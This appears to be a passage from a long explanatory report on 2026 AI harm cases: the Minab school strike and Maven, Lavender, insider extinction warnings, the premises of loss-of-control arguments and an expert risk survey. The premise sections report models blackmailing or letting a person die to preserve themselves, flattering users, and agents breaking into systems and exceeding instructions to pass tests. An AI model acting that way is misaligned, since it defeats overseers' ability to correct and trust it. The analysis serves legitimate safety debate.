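US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, or about 460 a day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, so the pace fell to roughly 290 a day after 11 March. These figures count targets struck rather than targets Maven proposed, and some of the targets came from older lists or Israeli intelligence. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools had cut some work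 from hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

### How the school came under attack

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Some pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families. The news agency AP has reconstructed the morning from videos, satellite images and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and school staff called parents and asked them to collect their children early. At 10:15 state media announced that all schools nationwide were closing.

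The time of the strike is uncertain by more than half an hour. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45, and a satellite image taken a quarter of an hour earlier shows the site undamaged. But one father told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door when the first missile hit.

The interval between the explosions is also disputed. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first missile, and the second missile hit that room. The father remembered two more blasts five or ten seconds after the first, which would have left no time to move anyone. A media organisation with government ties was present when he spoke, so he may not have spoken freely. The interval matters because officers could have called off the later missiles only if they had time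 to see what the first had done.

A Reuters investigation, published by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found signs of at least seven explosions across the school and its surroundings. AP could not establish how many munitions hit the school itself. Eight munitions experts examined a video for The Washington Post and identified a missile striking a nearby building as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires and that neither Iran nor Israel has.

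### How many people died

Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, so the early figures came mainly from Iranian state media. News organisations reported those figures differently, as a comparison with CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* shows.

| Origin of the figure | Deaths | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Minab, on the day, according to AP | At least 108 | Not given; the doctors thought it an undercount |
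| Iranian state media, according to The Washington Post | At least 175 | Many of them children |
| Iranian state media, according to AP | 168 | Not given |
| Iranian state media, according to CNN | At least 182 | 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts | 157 to 168 | 157 people identified: 123 children and 34 adults |

Reports give 168 both as the total death toll and as the number of children killed. Airwars' findings suggest it is the total. The group spent months checking identities and found 34 adults among the dead, including 26 school staff. If no more than 168 people died, at most 134 of them were children. All the children Airwars identified were 13 or younger. It estimates that 95 to 111 people were injured.

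### Why a school was on the target list

The school building had once been part of the naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence was built between the school and the base, the watchtowers were removed, and the building got three public entrances and walls painted blue and pink. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, and the school had its own website.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each target has an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. CNN reported that the DIA's data still described the school as part of the base, and that Central Command used that data to create the coordinates for the strike. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. The entry's exact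 contents are unclear. One person told The Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

An American analyst had recognised the building as a school in 2019. A US official told AP that this finding did not spread far enough among the intelligence and military staffs, and that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, is harsher in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, writing that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" and that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. The published evidence does not show whether the reporting channel failed and the analyst's note never reached the database, or whether someone read the note and made a serious error of judgment by dismissing it.

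There were other chances to catch the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a CNN investigation from July. One source told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but that its findings did not reach the database either. Sources also said the Pentagon's platform for preparing targets had built-in alerts for officers to recheck outdated intelligence. Three sources said senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency", because they were rushing to supply targets at the start of the war. If that is right, commanders knew that some of their data was years old, though not necessarily that this building was a school.

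The last chance to catch the error was an optional check. According to Albergotti, human reviewers look over targets in the final 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they normally ask for a computer-vision system to look for changes between satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. The procedure is weak because it depends on a reviewer already being suspicious, and a reviewer with an old label and no older photograph for comparison would have had little reason to be.

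Budget cuts may also have contributed to the strike. Hegseth had sharply reduced a Pentagon office that worked to protect civilians. Wes Bryant, who had worked there, told AP that the cuts stopped the office from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that the military must not attack. He said people at the Pentagon knew those lists were out of date.

### What has come out of the Pentagon's investigation

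The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what is known comes from anonymous officials. The first two stages of a standard damage assessment, finished within a week, indicated that the United States was responsible. A formal investigation followed in March. An official told NPR that the investigation would take months and include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026).

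A general from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a first version of the report in April, and Central Command has held it since. Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the usual third stage, a full review of the imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. One of his sources called this "damage control". A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that examining failures going back years had caused the delay.

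In July, about two dozen Democratic U.S. senators asked for the complete report and an unclassified version by July 20. In October, *美國五角大樓擬將伊朗學校致命空襲調查報告推遲至中期選舉後* (2026), from the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon had not publicly released it by early December. In 2021, by contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

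President Trump first suggested that Iran might have fired the missile. He later told Fox News that an American mistake or old intelligence was "possible", but doubted that any report could be conclusive. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

The legal case depends partly on the unpublished report. The law of war requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take such precautions. Just Security's analysis largely agrees, but calls a war crimes conviction unlikely because it would require intent, and a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic. The analysis does not discuss the alerts that CNN described, which would strengthen a dereliction charge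 if the unpublished report confirms them.

### The dispute over AI's part

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which one account attributed to "human error in wartime". A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the United States had been preparing targets in Iran for decades and that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. American forces made a similar mistake before this software existed, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because they had relied on an outdated map.

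Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Software can compare far more satellite images than people can, and even a web search would have found the school. This is a good argument for using AI to check targets, but it does not show that Maven was checking this one. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Post that feeding a model current and accurate data is the "biggest challenge".

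Klare's account is harder to reconcile with the others. He writes that Central Command's preliminary assessment found the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, yet he also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. An old list and a new one could both have been involved if Maven assigned a priority to an existing entry. The Post's sources did not know whether the school was among the hundreds of locations planners added in the weeks before the war.

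The argument that the pace was to blame does not depend on a software error. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that, given the speed and scale of the campaign, officers may not have rechecked older targets. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. Just Security suggests that the software may have passed on the old classification and made it seem more certain than it was. Commanders who had seen the alerts that their data was stale had less reason for false confidence, but it is not clear whether the alerts also appeared in Maven.

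Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. Military investigators have also examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame, so their report may contain the answer.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that a human made the final decision. This is consistent with Cooper's statement and the American rules, which require people to vet and approve every target, but it does not show whether the approval was an effective check. An officer who makes the final decision from a mislabelled file cannot correct the label without time and information from other sources. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It was suing the Trump administration at the time, after the government had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let the military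 use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

### Three meanings of "AI harm"

People who call Minab an AI harm may mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| AI made the error | Records showing that software, not a person, classified the building as military |
| The harm would not have occurred without AI | Pre-war plans showing that officers without Maven would have left the building out, or attacked it later |
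| AI made such errors more likely | Rates of wrongly approved targets, and review time per target, with and without the software |

The record counts against the claim that AI made the error. The building's label dated from when it was part of the base, and DIA or Central Command staff were responsible for keeping it current. Software may have copied the label into a new list without catching the error, but it would not have created the error.

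The second claim is close to the AI Incident Database's test of whether the harm would probably have happened anyway. Much of the evidence suggests that it could have. The naval base was a fixed target about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump had made Iran's navy a priority, so planners might well have put it on a first-day list without AI. But Iran closed its schools that morning, so the same missile a day later would probably have hit an almost empty building. Maven ranked targets by importance, and its speed may have let Central Command attack more of them in the first hours. Whether AI was necessary for the deaths therefore depends on how high the base ranked in the older plans, which remain secret.

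Simple arithmetic helps with the third claim. The expected number of mistaken strikes is the number of targets multiplied by the share wrongly approved. Suppose one target in 1,000 is a school, a clinic or another civilian site. A campaign against 1,000 targets would then hit one such site, and one against 5,500 would hit five or six. If hurried reviews doubled the error rate, the larger campaign would hit 11. Software can therefore lead to more deaths by increasing the number of strikes, even if it never misidentifies anything.

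This third claim has the most support, but that support is indirect. The number of targets was large, several sources describe hurried or missing checks, and AI shortened the work of preparing strikes. But the commanders who reportedly bypassed the alerts chose to hurry, and they might have done so even with slower tools. AI could also reduce the error rate if officers routinely used it to look for changes at old sites. Without error rates for comparable campaigns, nobody can tell which effect was larger. The deaths at Minab are well documented, but the case does not yet qualify as a documented AI harm because there is little documentation of AI's contribution to them.

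### The comparison with Lavender

AI reportedly played a more direct role in Israel's targeting in Gaza, through a system called Lavender. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender used surveillance data to score people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

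The officers also said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though not all of them would have come under attack. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

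If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender meets the first test, which Minab does not, because the software itself misclassified people. The brief reviews would also support the claim that AI made wrongful strikes more likely. Testimony from six officers who worked with the system is stronger evidence than speculation about an unpublished report. The main weakness is again the lack of records, which has kept outsiders from matching Lavender's errors to particular deaths.

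## The extinction warnings of September 2026

None of the cases so far threatened humanity's survival. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned on the social platform X that future AI systems might do so. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on *alignment* (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

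Coxon had worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means an AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking.

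Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that the timing helped, because Americans had turned against data centres in the preceding months. He also describes *availability cascades*, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence for or against his warning.

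### What the insiders claimed

According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, because researchers who see the danger carry on for fear that a rival will move faster if they stop. He did not accuse either company of faking the work. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to continue. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports his view that preventing a race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

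He also told CBS News (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, 2026) that AI is safe for people to use today. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared it would have to. His warning was therefore a forecast about future systems and did not reveal an accident.

Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees at AI companies were generally more worried. Zeteo listed nine researchers who spoke up within 72 hours, including Coxon and people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more" than he disagreed with him. But paddo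 notes that Amodei had just published an essay in which "pacing" AI development did not mean halting it.

Critics suspected that the warnings were marketing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports the charge that AI companies exaggerate their products' power to raise their value and attract regulation that favours them. Coxon doesn't fit this theory well, since he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still has equity in OpenAI. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* adds that researchers have been writing about this danger since the mid-2000s, long before these companies existed. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

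### How others responded

Paul Christiano wrote that a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control could come very soon. He was joining OpenAI's board and had previously headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction seemed a "not unreasonable" estimate. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" and said that markets, industry cooperation and engagement with government could limit the harm. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports all three responses and notes that the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time. Gary Marcus took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill everyone.

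The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, an AI agent whose developers have given it hacking tools, removed the model's safeguards, placed few limits on its actions and let it run for days unsupervised. He thinks companies should stop building these agents and that doing so would cost them almost no revenue.

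This describes the July break-in at Hugging Face well. It fits less well with the May incident in which an OpenAI agent tried to compromise an internal system during a spreadsheet task. Long unsupervised runs are also useful for ordinary work, so companies may be more reluctant to give them up than Newport expects.

Neither Michael's reply nor Newport's deals with the whole argument behind the warnings. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out in steps, which reduce to four premises:

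1. AI will come to exceed human abilities in most fields.
2. Developers cannot yet ensure what such systems aim at.
3. A system with other aims would have reason and means to resist correction.
4. People would fail to regain control in time.

If all four are true, people permanently lose control of AI. Extinction is a further step, because a system could rule people without killing them.

### Premise 1: AI will exceed human abilities widely

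Evidence for this premise has grown quickly. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers extinction too unlikely to discuss but describes current models as superhuman at pursuing goals in mathematics and software engineering. He cites OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, as one of the breakthroughs of 2026.

AI also helps build its successors. If each generation speeds up work on the next, progress could accelerate, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Lockwood quotes a January 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building the next generation autonomously. There is no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level. One reader discussing *The Problem*, a text on the dangers of superhuman AI, takes its main point to be that skilled humans are nowhere near the limit of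 possible mental ability in most fields.

Lambert objects that self-improvement will be "lossy". Models remain much weaker at intuition and creativity than at mathematics, and people still have to decide how an organisation uses its computers and staff. Faster coding does not remove those bottlenecks. He expects AI to become superhuman in more fields, but with smaller gains from self-improvement than insiders predict. Newport goes further and doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent at all.

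However, steady progress would also satisfy the premise, only later than a sudden explosion would. Slower progress would mainly weaken the fourth premise, by giving people more time. Lambert's point about uneven abilities matters more, because a system that far exceeds people at mathematics but plans badly in the physical world might never exceed them "in most fields", as the premise requires.

### Premise 2: Developers cannot ensure what AI aims at

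Few people in the industry dispute that alignment is unsolved. Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that developers can neither fully explain nor predict what happens inside their systems. Coxon told Axios that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which makes testing less useful than it once was.

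Wrong aims might also stay hidden until a system has more options. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, compared this to the human taste for sugar on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Someone watching early humans eat would have seen them choose fairly healthy food. The taste for sugar became an obvious problem only once humans were clever enough to make new foods.

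The best reply to this analogy with evolution is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run an AI company. Evolution could shape human desires only through genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life. AI training adjusts all of a network's numerical settings directly, so the results should follow the training much more closely. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because developers found problems and fixed them. Serious failures are also rare in normal use. Newport mentions that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records from coding agents and found no high-severity incidents.

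A critic who signs as S.K. replied to the essay point by point. One reply concerns GPT-4o, which learned to flatter its users because they rewarded flattery, although OpenAI's rules forbade it. Even if training shapes a model very precisely, the reward can differ from what the developers wanted. The July break-in strengthens this reply, because the agents knowingly exceeded their instructions to pass a test.

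The break-in does not show that the agents had lasting aims of their own. Lambert thinks they were trying to do their assigned task, using skills nobody knew they had. A reader of his newsletter replied that this is little comfort, because any widely used system will eventually receive badly worded or malicious instructions. The evidence therefore supports the premise as worded, that developers cannot *ensure* what a system aims at. It gives much less support to Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a mature AI's aims are almost certain to be incompatible with ours.

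### Premise 3: Such a system would resist correction

The argument relies on what philosophers call *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some intermediate steps help with almost any goal. A system told to maximise a factory's output can't do so if someone switches it off or changes its goal, and it can do more with extra money and computing power. It therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

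*But why would the AI kill us?* applies the same reasoning to human extinction. It argues that an AI indifferent to people would destroy them even if it did not hate them, because they use land and energy that it could put to other purposes and because they might try to stop it.

Tests in 2025 produced some behaviour of this kind. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and in a scenario Anthropic invented, models from several companies let a person die to preserve themselves. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and resembles human misconduct more than the alien drives that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. S.K. is not reassured by the resemblance, because people have committed genocide. A better objection may be that researchers designed these scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show what models can do under pressure but not how often they would do it.

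In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive because it would depend on them for electricity, chips and cables, much as animals depend on plants for oxygen. They also deny that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. When plants spread on land in the Devonian period, they changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction, although many of the species that died out were more intelligent than plants.

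AI's dependence on people is real, but it would end if machines could maintain themselves. Until then, it gives an AI a reason to keep some people working for it, but not to let them correct it. The Devonian example also partly supports the other side, because plants destroyed other species without hostile intent by changing the conditions those species lived in.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* concluded that today's AI systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. The extinction warnings rest on a claim about systems that do all this well, which nobody can observe yet.

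### Premise 4: People would not recover in time

Richards and colleagues object mainly to this premise. Before an AI could do without people, machines would have to run mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data-centre construction and all the supply chains between them. Robotics advances much more slowly than software, which developers can copy almost instantly. The essay calls each major step towards such an automated economy a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene. Giving an AI control of weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint.

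Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the objection as a formal argument. A dangerous superintelligence could arise only after passing several checkpoints: people would have to build it, give up control of its resources, automate the economy, let it gain access to terrible weapons and fail to switch it off. People can intervene at each checkpoint, so they can prevent the catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of the checkpoints would probably fail once a superintelligent system existed. The system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people into helping it, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to many places. It might also become so integrated into power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. Swoboda and colleagues find the earlier checkpoint of not building the system at all more promising. But people would have to recognise the danger in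 advance and agree to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

The second half of that reply has better evidence than the first. The claim that a superintelligence could get round every physical limit is speculative, and the argument for it partly assumes its conclusion by defining the system as better than people at nearly everything. Hacking a bank would not give the system a chip factory. If it killed everyone before it could run one, it would soon fail too, so a careful system would have to wait, which would give people more time. But a system that made a mistake could still kill everyone.

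Checkpoints worked only in part in 2026, as AI companies noticed a danger and reacted to it but soon resumed competing. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work to investigate after their agents broke into outside systems. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Yet Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

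Barnett and colleagues think people will get many chances to learn from failures. They expect a long middle stage in which AI can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world. They compare it to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world either. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method that works on weak systems must also work the first time on one strong enough to kill everyone. S.K. adds that a system may not resist control until it can win, in which case developers would see few failures to learn from during the middle stage. The July agents did not wait, which is mildly reassuring, but agents that successfully hid their aims would not appear in the record.

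### Whether anyone can test the argument

Barnett and colleagues also charge that the case for doom is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares take a model's bad behaviour as support and explain good behaviour by saying that training taught the model to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone. The biscuits do not rule out such a plan, but the suspicion is not worth believing without specific evidence.

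The criticism is fair to make of anyone who treats good behaviour as no evidence at all. A model's friendliness should count as some evidence, but less if the model detects that it is being watched. S.K. answers that no existing system could take over, so we learn little from the fact that none has tried. Researchers can at least partly test the premises, though nobody can safely run an experiment on the conclusion itself.

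| Premise | What would weaken it | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds people widely | Progress slows although AI does more of the research | Models outperform experts in fields far from mathematics and code |
| Developers can't ensure its aims | Researchers reliably predict how a model will act in new situations | Safety training keeps failing outside the situations it covered |
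| It would resist correction | More capable agents accept shutdown even when they believe nobody is watching | Resistance becomes more common as agents improve |
| People would not recover | Companies catch break-outs within minutes and stop when they find a serious danger | Break-outs last longer and rivals refuse to slow down |

If the sceptics are right that developers can make AI safe by fixing each version, serious break-outs should become rarer as models improve. Barnett and colleagues expected the most plausible risks to resemble known faults such as *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The July break-in was close to reward hacking, though on a scale they did not describe.

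### The second route: deliberate misuse

AI might also cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what someone asks. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the debate pays too much attention to rogue AI. He sees the basic danger as the power that superintelligence would confer and how easily people could then create dangerous technologies. He argues that people who find rogue AI implausible wrongly dismiss existential risk as a whole.

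The usual examples are biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers had a drug-discovery AI system search for poisons instead. It generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. They worry that similar methods could apply to pathogens, and that language models could give expert knowledge to many more people while the cost of making genetic material falls.

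This route does not depend on the second or third premise, because the harmful aim comes from a person. The evidence for it is also more familiar. Criminals and states already use AI to attack computer networks, as the espionage campaign run with Claude showed. Researchers can run controlled trials of how much a model helps a novice with part of a dangerous task, which they cannot do with a superintelligence.

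Someone with a list of toxic molecules would still have to make the substance and spread it. Lambert thinks AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure are worth debating, but acknowledges that none has happened yet. Killing every person on Earth would be harder than killing millions, and few attackers would want to do it. The evidence for misuse is therefore a stronger reason to fear a catastrophe than the evidence for misalignment, but a weak reason to expect extinction.

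Misuse and misalignment also need different remedies. Better alignment could make misuse worse if it only made models more obedient, so developers also need to restrict access to models and train them to refuse dangerous requests. Those safeguards would do little against a system that pursued its own aims.

### What a p(doom) expresses

Hubinger's figure is a *p(doom)*, a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% considers the catastrophe about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

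The probability that a superintelligence would cause extinction can't be calculated from past cases, as an airline's accident rate can, because no civilisation is known to have built one. Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20%, told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

Breaking a p(doom) into the four premises can show where it comes from. Suppose someone gives the first an 80% chance, the second 60% if the first is true, and the third and fourth 50% each if those before them are true. Multiplying the four gives a 12% chance of permanently losing control. Lowering every estimate by ten percentage points reduces the result to about 6%, and raising them by ten increases it to about 23%, so modest disagreements at each step can produce a fourfold difference. To get the chance of extinction, that person would still have to estimate how likely a loss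 of control is to kill everyone, then add the risk from misuse.

Published figures vary even more. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of doom at 99.99% and Elon Musk has put it at about 20%, while Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These people are not all estimating the same event, so averaging their numbers would be meaningless. Hubinger meant the death of all humans within ten years. Amodei's 25% was the chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. That could include much milder outcomes, and it had no deadline.

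A p(doom) can change with mood as well as evidence. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an employee of an AI safety organisation recalls holding an estimate of 5 to 15% in "a kind of emotional vibes way" without really believing that anything so extreme would happen. The employee later decided this was a mistake.

Forecasters can earn trust by making many predictions that others can check. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. A good record on next year's AI progress would be only a weak reason to listen to a forecaster about extinction, because the two questions are so different. Hubinger thinks humanity is more likely than not to survive to 2036, so its survival would not prove him wrong.

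People outside the laboratories may hear a 10% p(doom) as a firmer estimate than people inside them do. Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe with the next generation of aircraft. An engineer who said that would normally have test results showing what was likely to fail. Inside an AI company, according to Axios, the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

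## How experts rank present and catastrophic risks

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is one person's estimate, but several research teams have surveyed hundreds or thousands of specialists about AI risk. In two recent studies, the teams asked different people different questions, so both results can be right even though they seem to contradict each other. In one, experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. In the other, only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk when asked what worries them most.

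### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds. The survey used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for well-known experts to sway the group, and repeated rounds help resolve disagreements that arise only because people read a question differently.

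The team took its 24 risks from the MIT Risk Repository. They range from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Eighty-four rated weapons and cyberattacks.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. An expert who was not very worried about a risk might put 40 points on "minor", 35 on "substantial", 20 on "severe" and 5 on "catastrophic". The published chance of a catastrophe is the average number of points that experts gave to "catastrophic", the top level.

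They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team kept the second description to a sentence to avoid anchoring people on a particular number or policy, so the experts may have imagined quite different measures from one another.

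### What counted as a catastrophe

The severity scale covers ten types of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None or slight irregularities |
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
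| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

The $6.3 billion theft from Binance would be "severe" on this scale, leaving aside the dispute over how much AI contributed to it. It would need to be about 16 times as large to be "catastrophic". No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The team first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

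Present harms could add up to a "catastrophe" on this scale without any single catastrophic event. One expert who rated discrimination doubted that pragmatic measures could keep its cost below $20 billion a year. At that rate, the total would reach $100 billion in five years.

The columns may not match each other in severity either. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. An expert who gave a risk a 20% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking mainly of money, lives or political collapse, and the published averages do not separate these.

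### What the Delphi experts expected

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers harm that people deliberately use AI to cause. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, such as deceive people or break into networks, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in both categories.

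Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. These figures can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because they are not, and one disaster could count under several headings. Eighteen independent risks of exactly 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing this kind of conclusion from their figures.

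The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks also does not show which threats the experts feared, because the category includes better malware, autonomous weapons, and biological and nuclear weapons.

All 272 experts could also pick up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks they had not rated. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and influence with 22.1%. If everyone had made three picks and spread them evenly, each risk would have received 12.5%. One expert who chose weapons and cyberattacks gave phishing and voice-cloning scams as a reason, because they were "already materialising". Choosing this category therefore did not always mean that mass death was an expert's main concern.

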